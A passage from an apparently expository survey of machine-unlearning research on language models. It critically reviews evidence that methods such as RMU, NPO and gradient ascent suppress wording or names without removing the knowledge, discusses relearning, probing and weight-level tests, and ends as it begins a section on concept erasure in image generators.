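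One early method targeted the distinctive words. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich had a language model list terms peculiar to the books and suggest generic replacements. "Hogwarts", for example, might be replaced with a made-up name for a school of magic. The researchers took the original model's next-token predictions on the altered text and trained that model to make the same predictions on the real text. After this training, the model should continue a sentence about Harry as it would one about any other boy.

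This worked well by their own measure of familiarity with the books. Lynch, Guo and colleagues re-examined the model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). It still showed little familiarity on that measure, but it answered set questions on the books about as well as the original model, and its activations still held comparable information about them. It had also lost some knowledge of related subjects. The method had changed how the model continued text about Harry Potter more than it had changed the model's knowledge of the books.

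### How little text is enough

Pal and colleagues found that unlearning with a random 5% of a forget set worked about as well as unlearning with all of it. If unlearning removed facts one at a time, the full set should have removed more, because it contains more facts. They used a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge whose standard forget set has 600 articles. They measured effectiveness as the percentage of four-option questions the model gets wrong, so random guessing scores 75 on average. The original model scored 35.35. After unlearning with the RMU method, it scored 69.46 with all 600 articles and 72.03 with a random 5% of them. More careful ways of choosing the 5% made little difference.

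The set of 30 articles needed 20 passes, compared with one for the set of 600. Both amount to 600 article readings, so the comparison holds the amount of training roughly fixed and changes only the variety of the texts, which mattered very little.

The same was true of the Harry Potter books. In this test, the researchers started from a model that someone had fine-tuned on the books, and they could compare it with one fine-tuned without them:

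| Model | Questions about the books | Reproducing their text | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned on the books | 58.3 | 99.6 | 67.0 |
| fine-tuned without the books | 28.9 | 14.3 | 74.5 |
| RMU, whole forget set | 18.7 | 5.4 | 40.3 |
| RMU, random 5% | 19.4 | 4.0 | 54.6 |
| NPO, whole forget set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| NPO, random 5% | 3.5 | 0.0 | 36.2 |

The second row shows the target for successful removal, a model that never had the books in its fine-tuning data. It still scores 28.9 on questions about the books, probably because Harry Potter also appeared in its earlier training data. All four unlearned models score lower, and they have also lost a good deal of other knowledge. NPO's score of zero overshoots the target.

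To explain why so little text is enough, Pal and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model mark the keywords in the small biology sets, meaning every word related to chemistry, biology or disease. They then ran RMU on the keywords alone, in their original order. After 300 passes, this produced most of the effect of the full articles. A random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of the keywords in the whole set, which may be why small samples work so well.

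A string of keywords contains no facts, so training on keywords cannot have removed facts one by one. It must have changed how the model responds to the vocabulary, or to the subject the vocabulary brings up. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the test questions use the same technical vocabulary. Running RMU on the articles with the keywords removed, and testing the models on questions in plain language, would help.

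Some evidence suggests that the knowledge was still there. The researchers used an automated search to find text that makes the model answer a question when placed before it. Adding this text lowered unlearning effectiveness from 69.46 to 47.71 for the full forget set and from 72.03 to 51.29 for the random 5%. Changing only the prompt undid 64% of the unlearning in the first model and 57% in the second.

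### Which words the answer depends on

Zhang and colleagues looked at the words in the question. They removed one token at a time from a prompt x and measured how much less probable the model's answer y became:

contribution of token i = LP(x, y) − LP(x without token i, y)

LP is the average log-probability per token of the answer. The answer depends most on the tokens with the largest positive contributions to LP. The researchers counted the model as keeping its focus if the cosine similarity between these tokens before and after unlearning was above 0.5. For example, if the key tokens were "Harry" and "Potter" before and only "Harry" after, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model counts as keeping its focus.

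In one news example, the question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted. The original model answered 6.5%, and its answer depended on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, the model answered 7%, and those words no longer mattered much. Averaged over six unlearning methods, the models kept their focus this often:

| Test | Answer retained | Answer forgotten |
|---|---|---|
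| news | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| hazardous knowledge | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. The table only weakly supports this, because they measured focus relative to whatever answer the model gave. Even if unlearning didn't affect the model's focus, the words that make "7%" probable after unlearning may differ from the words that made "6.5%" probable before. A better test would measure how much each word contributes to the correct answer before and after unlearning.

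Their second experiment is more convincing because it intervenes on the prompt. They took questions the model could no longer answer after unlearning and added a short instruction to focus on some of the original key tokens, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern". They left the weights unchanged and always took the model's most probable output. This restored 51.2% of the lost answers about the news and 30.7% of those about the books. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question restored only 33.8% and 15.3%.

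The rates depended heavily on the unlearning method. On news, emphasis restored 83.3% of what the researchers had removed by subtracting weight changes learned from the forget set, but only 9.5% of what they had removed with RMU. They also tried several combinations of key tokens for each question, which gave the model several chances to be right. Luck is unlikely to explain half of the news answers, since most of these questions ask for a particular name or number. It could explain much more of the 54.4% restored on the hazardous-knowledge questions, which have four options, because three independent guesses would include the right one 58% of the time. Emphasising random words from the question would show how much comes from luck.

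### One fact in four forms

The tests so far mostly changed the forget set or the prompt's emphasis, but Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, changed the form of the question. For example, a user could test whether a model knows that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947 by asking when he was born, giving it a sentence with the year left blank, or offering several years as multiple-choice answers. The user could also ask the model to spell its answer one character at a time, so that it has to produce different tokens from those in the forget set.

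They tested this with 200 public figures. One of the methods was refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about a person. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct answer, with the relative change in brackets:

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
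| refusal training | 19.3 (−58.12%) | 51.1 (−34.03%) | 67.4 (−5.67%) | 34.3 (−19.23%) |
| gradient ascent | 26.5 (−42.47%) | 39.5 (−48.95%) | 57.2 (−20.03%) | 36.3 (−14.62%) |
| NPO | 24.5 (−46.81%) | 36.1 (−53.37%) | 57.5 (−19.63%) | 35.1 (−17.33%) |
| concept redirection | 13.1 (−71.47%) | 31.3 (−59.62%) | 54.0 (−24.50%) | 30.3 (−28.72%) |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, which are closest to its training examples, and did almost nothing on multiple-choice questions. It also cut the probability of correct answers to direct questions about other people by 48.11%. So the model had mostly learned to refuse direct questions, whoever they were about.

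Gradient ascent and NPO, which train on ordinary text, worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank questions as on direct questions, but had less effect when the answer was a letter or a string of characters. Ye and colleagues infer that these methods suppress particular tokens, such as "1947", without removing the fact. This resembles the steering experiments in which a direction for social norms mostly affected the answer letters.

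The multiple-choice figures make the gap look larger than it is. A model that knew nothing would still give the right one of four options a probability of 25%, so unlearning could at most lower the probability from 71.5% to 25%. Gradient ascent achieved about 31% of that possible drop, not so far below its 42% on direct questions. Refusal training achieved only about 9%, so it did fail to transfer. Guessing isn't a problem for the spelled-out answers, where gradient ascent did only a third as well as on direct questions.

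### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues argue that nobody can train against every possible form of a question, so an unlearning method should target what all the forms have in common, the model's concept of Stephen King. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, makes the model treat King as someone else. Each layer transforms a token's vector in two steps. The first produces an intermediate list of numbers k, and the second multiplies k by a matrix W. The method changes W at one layer:

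1. Run five sentences that contain "Stephen King" and average k over the last token of the name. Call the result k_King.
2. Do the same for "Donald Trump", but record the layer's activation, and subtract King's activation from it. Call the difference d.
3. Change W so that k_King now produces an output shifted by d, while the outputs for ordinary text stay the same.

Their formula for the new matrix simplifies. For any intermediate list k, the edit changes the layer's output by

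d × (k · Pk_King) / (1 + k_King · Pk_King)

where P removes the directions that the model uses for ordinary text, which they estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. For the name itself, the fraction is close to 1 as long as enough of k_King is left after P. For a k at right angles to Pk_King, it is zero and nothing changes.

The method had the largest effect on Llama in all four forms, as the table's last row shows. It lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by at most 7.82%, and it took 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for one of the other methods. The edited model's answers were fluent but false. It gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel and Queens as the location of King's childhood home. The model now produces falsehoods about a real person, which a refusal would have avoided, though a developer who wants to protect King's privacy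 may not mind.

However, the formula also suggests that the edit could miss descriptions of the person. The edit acts on text in proportion to how much its intermediate activation resembles the one for the name, so a question about "the author of *Carrie*" would trigger it only if the model computes a similar activation at that layer. The method worked best in fairly early layers, where a model may not yet have worked out whom a description refers to. All four forms of question still name the person, so Ye and colleagues' results can't show whether they redirected the concept or the name. Redirecting the name to random noise worked only slightly less well than redirecting it to a real person, so much of the benefit seems to come from preventing the model from recognising the name.

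### Asking about someone without the name

To find out whether knowledge survives without the name, a researcher has to ask about it without using the name. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. Each question gives one fact about an unnamed person and asks which of four other facts is about the same person. For example, a question might say that "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct option would be another fact about Jeff Bezos.

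The benchmark needed two revisions because models used shortcuts to rule out wrong options. In the first version, a "she" in the question ruled out the options about men. After the pronouns were replaced, models used dates to rule out people from other periods, and phrases such as "Best Actress" still gave away a person's gender. In the final version, the people in the wrong options have the same gender as the subject and belong to roughly the same generation.

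Before any unlearning, models did better when Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question. They conclude that knowledge in language models is "lexically anchored", meaning that a model needs the name to retrieve it. But a question without the name also requires more knowledge. With the name, the model has to recognise one fact about Bezos, and without it, two. Suppose that a model knows each fact with the same probability q, independently, and guesses among the four options otherwise. Its accuracy should then be 25 + 75q with the name and 25 + 75q² without it. The last column uses the score with the name to predict the score without it:

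| Model and people | With name | Without name | Predicted without name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, famous technology figures | 74.5% | 62.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4, famous actors | 96.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, lesser-known actors | 77.6% | 56.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, famous actors | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lesser-known actors | 78.4% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

The prediction is crude, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the largest drop and nearly all of Claude's drop. The scores are therefore only weak evidence that models depend on the names themselves.

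The benchmark is more useful for testing unlearning. Maharjan and Liu wrote 300 questions and answers that mention Elon Musk by name and used them as a forget set. They then tested the models on ShadowBench questions about Musk that the original models had answered correctly, and on questions about related people as a control. One of their methods, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The first column of numbers measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones when the question names Musk:

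| Model and method | Overlap, Musk named | Correct, Musk unnamed | Correct, other people | Reasoning names Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.311 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.112 | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama, original | 0.288 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, NPO | 0.130 | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

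Qwen after NPO is the clearest case of unlearning that blocked the name and left the rest. Its answers to questions that name Musk got much worse, yet it still answered 64.9% of the questions that don't name him correctly, compared with 75.8% for other people. In one reasoning trace, the unlearned model identified Musk as the subject of a question about the Hyperloop and used his name to pick an option about Neuralink. After gradient ascent and gradient difference, the overlap for named questions had hardly fallen, so those two rows can't show the same effect. Llama after NPO did badly on questions about everyone, which points to general damage.

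Maharjan and Liu emphasise the last column, where Qwen's reasoning named the supposedly forgotten person about nine times out of ten. The prompt encourages this because it includes an instruction to work out which real person the question describes. The result shows that the model can still get from a description to the name, but not that it would do so without being told to.

They repeated the NPO test with five more people. As with Musk, the reasoning usually named the person when the questions were about a famous tennis player or a famous actor, though accuracy was 79.0% for the player and only 36.6% for the actor. For three lesser-known people, the reasoning never contained the name, but the model still answered 60 to 90% of the questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu think the model links these people's attributes directly to each other. If so, a filter that checks for the name would miss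 the leak. Scores such as 60.0%, 62.5% and 90.0% suggest there were few questions per person, so these three results are tentative.

### Nicknames, descriptions and gaps

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) ran a wider audit of five unlearning methods, including their own, on Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts used only an alias, some used only a description, and others gave a clue about the person's relations to others or hid the name. They also tested other languages and multi-turn conversations.

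Their own method first computes a difference-in-means direction for each person, using prompts about other people as the contrast. They suppress this direction whenever an activation extends unusually far along it, then train the model to behave the same way without the suppression. This training also penalises the tokens of the person's name and the facts the original model would have given.

| Prompt | Recovered from original model | Recovered after their method |
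|---|---|---|
| names the person | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| alias only | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| description only | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| name hidden | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| all types | 63.9% | 20.2% |

The unlearning method lowered recovery for every type of prompt, so it did more than block one name. But it worked best when the prompt named the person. When the prompt hid the name, recovery fell by less than half.

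The four other methods had overall recovery rates of 54.4 to 74.6%, and three of them were above the original model's 63.9%. It would be surprising if unlearning made a person easier to recover. A simpler explanation is that the researchers evidently didn't use the same number of prompts for every model. For prompts that name the person, the original model's score of 77.14% is 54 out of 70, but the other four methods' scores are all multiples of 1/33, such as 72.73% and 54.55%.

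A second comparison avoids this problem, because every model answered the same 750 prompts. When the prompt left out the person's name, an alias appeared in 31.1% of the original model's answers, compared with 7.0% for Mahmood and colleagues' method and between 15.2% and 35.3% for the others. Words associated with the person appeared in 17.9% of the original model's answers, 4.7% for their method and 14.1% to 21.3% for the others. Most of the other methods therefore had little effect when the name was absent. But counting aliases favours a method whose training penalises the tokens of the name, so the fall in associated words is better evidence that Mahmood and colleagues' method affected more than the name.

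The method's effect still depended on the form of the question. On an outside benchmark with four singers, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave fell from 0.742 to 0.362 for direct questions, but only from 0.788 to 0.601 for fill-in-the-blank questions. In some tests, the method also suppressed related musicians it wasn't meant to remove, so part of the direction for one singer seems to represent music or fame. On a smaller Llama model, the person's name disappeared from the answers entirely, so a check that only searched for the name would have passed the model, but the probability of words associated with the person was about three times as high as before.

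### When only the name is missing

Models can keep knowledge after losing a name, but *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that losing the name can affect other things too. The researchers gave models programming problems that call for one of 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. A solution counted only if it passed the tests within a time limit based on the algorithm's speed.

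One experiment blocked tokens related to an algorithm's name while four models were writing, but left their weights unchanged. This removed nothing from the models, yet their average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points. Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor was hardly affected. The largest drops were for harder algorithms, such as Manacher's for finding palindromes and Pollard's rho for factoring numbers.

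The models seem to use the name as a cue in their own reasoning. If a model can write "this is a job for Manacher's algorithm", the steps that usually follow the name become easier to produce. In a similar test in ShadowBench, Maharjan and Liu told Qwen not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning, and its accuracy on questions it had previously got right fell from 100% to 63%. That instruction also gives the model a second task, which might lower accuracy by itself. Blocking tokens could also interfere with ordinary words and code that share them, so a good control would block equally common tokens unrelated to the algorithm.

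With the name blocked, the share of algorithms that a model solved at least once fell only from 98.8% to 92.5%. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues trained three smaller models to stop disclosing an algorithm, all three failed every attempt at the problem for 9 of the 20 algorithms.

But these unlearned models' answers about an algorithm were a poor guide to whether they could use it. After unlearning Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, one Qwen model revealed nothing about it in any of the test questions, yet still solved 96.1% of the programming problems that call for it. The model may have kept the algorithm or reinvented it, since the idea is simple, and we can't tell which from the success rate. Further training after unlearning can provide more evidence, because knowledge that is still in the model should come back quickly.

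The 23.2-point fall is a useful baseline for other unlearning studies because it came from a model that had lost no knowledge. If unlearning lowers a score by a similar amount, researchers should block the name in the original model and check whether its score falls as far.

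## Testing what brief retraining brings back

Suppose a model has learned the birth years of a thousand invented people and, after unlearning, no longer gives them. A researcher trains it briefly on 800 of the years and asks for the other 200. One person's birth year gives no clue to another's, so if the model now gets most of the 200 right, the years must have stayed in its weights.

This is the strictest form of relearning test. A looser form retrains the model on the removed facts themselves and checks whether it learns them faster than if it had never known them, but the researcher then has to decide how much faster is suspicious.

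Even the strict form needs controls. The researcher should give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, because any improvement there must come from the retraining. She should hold out facts that nobody could infer from the retraining texts, which rules out testing a person's nationality after retraining on their birthplace. If she compares two retraining sets, she should use the same number of training steps for both, or one may restore more only because it changed the model more.

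### Recovering facts that the retraining left out

An early and clean version of the test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a definition. Unlearning has removed a fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the fact itself been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, for example, and nothing in the weights should depend on whether the year was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

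I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights after it. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, but if retraining on unrelated facts recovers the answer, it can't be zero.

Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on four collections of facts. Three covered things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The fourth gave random birth years to invented names, and they taught it to the model by fine-tuning. They unlearned five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The score was

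recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the three collections from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers). Guessing inflates this figure a little, since the questions had four options. For example, if the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would still have 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

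For the invented birth years, the recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that only guessed would have a rate of at least 25%, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks of invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from the original training.

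As expected, a control model that had never learned the birth years scored close to chance after the same retraining, reaching at most 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it was the best result from several training settings, and the best of several chance-level scores is usually above 25%.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those years, compared with 82% on other people's birth years. Brief retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to 83%.

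A low recovery rate is harder to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger point out, a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Exposing some facts would then not expose the rest.

### When the retraining teaches the answers

Later work showed how much the never-trained control matters. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it could not have learned about its authors beforehand. Its accuracy still rose significantly on held-out questions about other authors in the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to spurious correlations in TOFU. Without such a control, a researcher would have counted the rise as recovered knowledge.

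Prompts can raise the same problem. Pal and colleagues undid much of their unlearning by placing optimised text before each question, but such text might supply answers instead of bringing them out. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions would fit, since they take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. However, in the study they were examining, the researchers had optimised the text on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits. That text could hardly have held the other answers, though the model might have learned from it how to handle the format.

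Feng and colleagues found that a model tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the retraining texts had the same format as the unlearning texts. A test with mismatched formats could therefore recover little and make hidden knowledge seem gone.

### The same person or the same sentence

Benign relearning is the return of forgotten content after retraining on texts that don't contain it. One natural explanation is that these texts restore the content because they are related to its topic. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, supported this by reporting that texts closer in topic to the forgotten content restored more of it.

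In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the comparison. The retraining sets differed in size, and the benchmark scored each one after a single pass, so larger sets gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement per set could fall at a peak for one and a dip for another. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text restored about as much as passages about Harry.

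Yoon and colleagues propose that recovery depends on sentence form. They measure the similarity of two texts as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Turning "Harry" into "Barry" takes one edit in five letters, so the similarity is 0.8.

To separate form from topic, they took a Llama 2 model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tested it on questions that ask for those authors' full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same ten people, and another had name questions about different people:

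| Questions | Example | Similarity to the forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City …? | |
| same people, other facts | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.2349 |
| different people, names | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei …? | 0.4513 |

Unrelated texts score above zero on this measure because they share letters and spaces. The placeholder text had a similarity of 0.18 to the Harry Potter material, so 0.2349 is not far above what unrelated text would score.

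The next table shows how many of the forgotten names came back in one set of runs. The control is a model that had learned only the other 190 authors.

| Retraining steps | Same people, other facts | Different people, names | Control, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

With only ten forgotten authors, 80% is probably eight names. But the gap between eight and zero is too large to be chance, and with each of three unlearning methods, retraining on name questions also restored more than retraining on other facts. The control shows that the retraining did not teach the names.

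The result is more surprising than the labels of the two sets suggest, because the questions about the same people already contain their names. Retraining on questions containing "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" did not help the model produce that name when it was asked who was born in Kuwait City. The type of task may also explain the result, since the name questions and the forgotten ones both go from a description to a name, while the other questions start from the name. Retraining on name questions with very different wording would show how much of the effect comes from the wording and how much from the task.

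A further experiment gives more direct evidence that unlearning affects wording. Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, up to "is", and let the unlearned model continue. The model gave the right name about 90% of the time without retraining. They also measured how improbable unlearning had made each part of the answer, and found that it increasingly suppressed the stock phrases more than the names.

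The suppression therefore depended more on the form of the sentence than on the person. The developer chose the forget set by person, but its questions and answers about names repeated nearly the same phrases, so the model could meet the training objective by avoiding those phrases. Anything that made the phrases probable again also brought back the names.

Sentence form can't explain every case of recovery. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn plain statements and then retrained it on multiple-choice questions, which look quite different, yet most of the accuracy returned. The placeholder text is another exception. It was about as similar to the Harry Potter material as the related passages were, which fits their equal effects, but all these similarities were low. Some suppression may be so fragile that almost any further training weakens it.

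Yoon and colleagues also tried the comparison on knowledge from a model's original training. They had the model unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then retrained it on similar questions about other stories, such as one about Gandalf's signature spell. This restored the answers far better than retraining on passages about Harry Potter did, although those passages contained answers to five of the ten test questions. However, some scores were higher than before unlearning, which recovery alone can't explain. The model had no chat training, so the retraining may also have taught it to answer trivia questions. Giving the original model the same retraining would show how much this contributed to the gain.

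### Varying the sentences before unlearning

If repeated phrasing is the problem, a developer can vary it. Yoon and colleagues did this with a method they call syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each name question in the forget set, and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. One new version began "Someone born in Kuwait City" and ended by asking who the person was. The method lowered the similarity between the forget set and the name questions about other people from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

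After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining brought back none of the names. Supplying the opening of the answer recovered 30% of them after 25 unlearning steps and none at later steps. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep. Its answers about the retained authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

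The retraining test was easier for this model, though, because it used the old phrasing, which no longer resembled the forget set. Retraining on name questions in the new styles would be a harder test. The test that supplies the opening of the answer is better evidence, because the rewriting changed only the questions.

Varied wording also helps unlearning when it is used earlier, while the model is first learning the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people, using either one description per fact or several paraphrases. The models trained on paraphrases were better at producing the facts in response to new wordings, yet unlearning worked better on them. Facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them in the same passage as facts it was meant to keep. Developers can apply these findings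 when fine-tuning on private records, but not to a model that has already learned them.

### Checking whether the weights changed

Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge without retraining. The last step of the layer computation that Ye and colleagues edited multiplies an intermediate list k by a matrix, so its output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in the weights:

output = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k₃v₃ + …

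The stored vectors v are fixed, and the numbers k depend on the current text. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched for stored vectors that belong to particular concepts. They listed the tokens that each vector promotes, had GPT-4 score how clearly the list expressed one concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. One vector in LLaMA 2, for example, promoted "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it substantially changed the model's answers about that vector's concept but had little effect on answers about other concepts. The remaining 285 vectors, from two models, form the ConceptVectors benchmark.

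They then unlearned the concepts and compared each vector before and after. The last two columns give the similarity between the model's new answers and its original ones, where 1 means no change. The results are for LLaMA 2:

| Method | Cosine, before and after | Overlap of promoted tokens | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
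| NPO | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT (edits selected layers) | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the stored vector | 0.179 | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference and NPO changed the answers drastically but left the vectors almost unchanged. The vectors also stayed active on questions about ten of the concepts, with an average activation of 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after gradient difference. Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

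A cosine of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any brief fine-tuning may move each stored vector only slightly. The study would need the same measurement after unrelated fine-tuning for comparison. Hong and colleagues examined only one type of component, and they acknowledge that the methods may have removed knowledge from other parts of the model.

The vectors are also less specific than you would expect from how they were selected. Damaging one changed answers about other concepts nearly as much as answers about its own. In the second model, OLMo, answers about the concept itself changed less than answers about other concepts on one of the two similarity measures. Hong and colleagues also found the vectors through readable words, so they would have missed knowledge in vectors like Nadaf's, which work without promoting recognisable words.

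### Reading answers from the middle layers

A model can keep an answer in its activations without ever outputting it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (x, s), where s encodes a forgotten birth year, and the output layer ignores s. The model's output then reveals nothing about the year, but a probe on the activation can read it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the information reaching the output can be zero while the information in the activation is arbitrarily large.

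To find out whether this happens in practice, they trained a new output layer as a probe on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions and answers the model was meant to forget, then tested it on the other 20%. These probes write an answer, while ordinary probes choose between categories. For most unlearning methods, the probes recovered more than the model's own answers revealed. In one example from the news, the correct answer was 2005. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave 2005.

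Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report results for the same probe on a model that never learned the facts, so some of the probe's success may come from its own training. An output layer for LLaMA 2 7B has about 131 million trainable parameters, although they call the probe lightweight. On TOFU, the training and test questions came from the same 20 authors, so the probe could have learned facts about an author in training that helped it answer the test questions about that author.

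Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains the model against such probes. It minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe

where L_probe is the average error of the best probes they can train at several layers, and α and β set the weights. The minus sign rewards the model for making the probes fail. They built PARS on NPO and compared the two before and after 75 steps of retraining on part of the forget set. Lower scores mean that the model reveals less:

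| Test | Original | NPO, before → after | PARS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts about fictitious authors | 26.7 | 18.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 20.4 |
| facts from news articles | 63.7 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 40.1 → 45.3 |
| exact text of news articles | 56.3 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 0.9 → 26.8 |

PARS resisted retraining better on the news articles, but it lost its whole advantage on the fictitious authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that its news scores after retraining were 61% lower for exact text and 19% lower for facts than those of a method designed to resist relearning. By the scores they report, they were only 35% and 10% lower.

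After this retraining, two of the other methods had exact-text scores of 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3. The retraining used some of the forgotten texts, so these scores reflect both recovery and new learning. Deeb and Roger's design avoids mixing the two.

Comparisons of activations need a reference too, because two models trained on the same data will differ inside. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) built one for image classifiers by training ten models from scratch without one class of images. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. On images of the missing class, another model trained without it had an average similarity of 0.800 to the ten. Like the retrained models, a model that had unlearned the class with a method called SCRUB never identified it correctly, but its similarity to the ten was only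 0.517. The original model, which could still identify the class, scored 0.580.

A low similarity could come from damage to the model as well as from hidden knowledge that survived unlearning. Either could explain why another unlearned model scored 0.087, far below the original. Yong and colleagues therefore also retrained the unlearned models on a few images of the class, and report that the mismatched models recovered it faster.

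### From surviving facts to a concept

If the controls hold, recovery shows that information was still in the weights, but not that the model had a single concept of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The ten names could be ten separate associations that unlearning suppressed by making one kind of sentence improbable.

The pattern of recovery can give some evidence about what unlearning acted on. If retraining on an author's birthplace brought back that author's genre, parents and awards, but nothing about the other forgotten authors, the suppression would seem to be organised by person. Yoon and colleagues found nearly the reverse for names. But even if recovery were organised by person, it would mainly be evidence of how the suppression worked, and the model might organise the underlying knowledge differently.

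Whether retraining recovers anything depends heavily on how hard the researcher tries. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments with fictitious authors, retraining a small set of added weights restored names faster than retraining the whole model, so a researcher who tried only whole-model retraining could underestimate what remained. Before concluding that the knowledge is gone, she should run the same procedure on a model in which she has hidden similar facts, as Deeb and Roger did with birth years. If the procedure can't recover those facts, its failure on the unlearned model is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

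## Testing concept removal in image generators

Developers of image generators also remove concepts by name. A company might want its model to stop imitating Van Gogh's paintings, or to stop drawing Mickey Mouse for copyright reasons. Concept erasure is meant to change the model so that it no longer produces a named style, object or person. The prompt "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" should then produce something else, but the model may still be able to imitate his style if prompted in another way.

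### From a prompt to a picture

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to captioned pictures and trained a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and repeats a step, say, 50 times, each time predicting the noise and removing a little of it.

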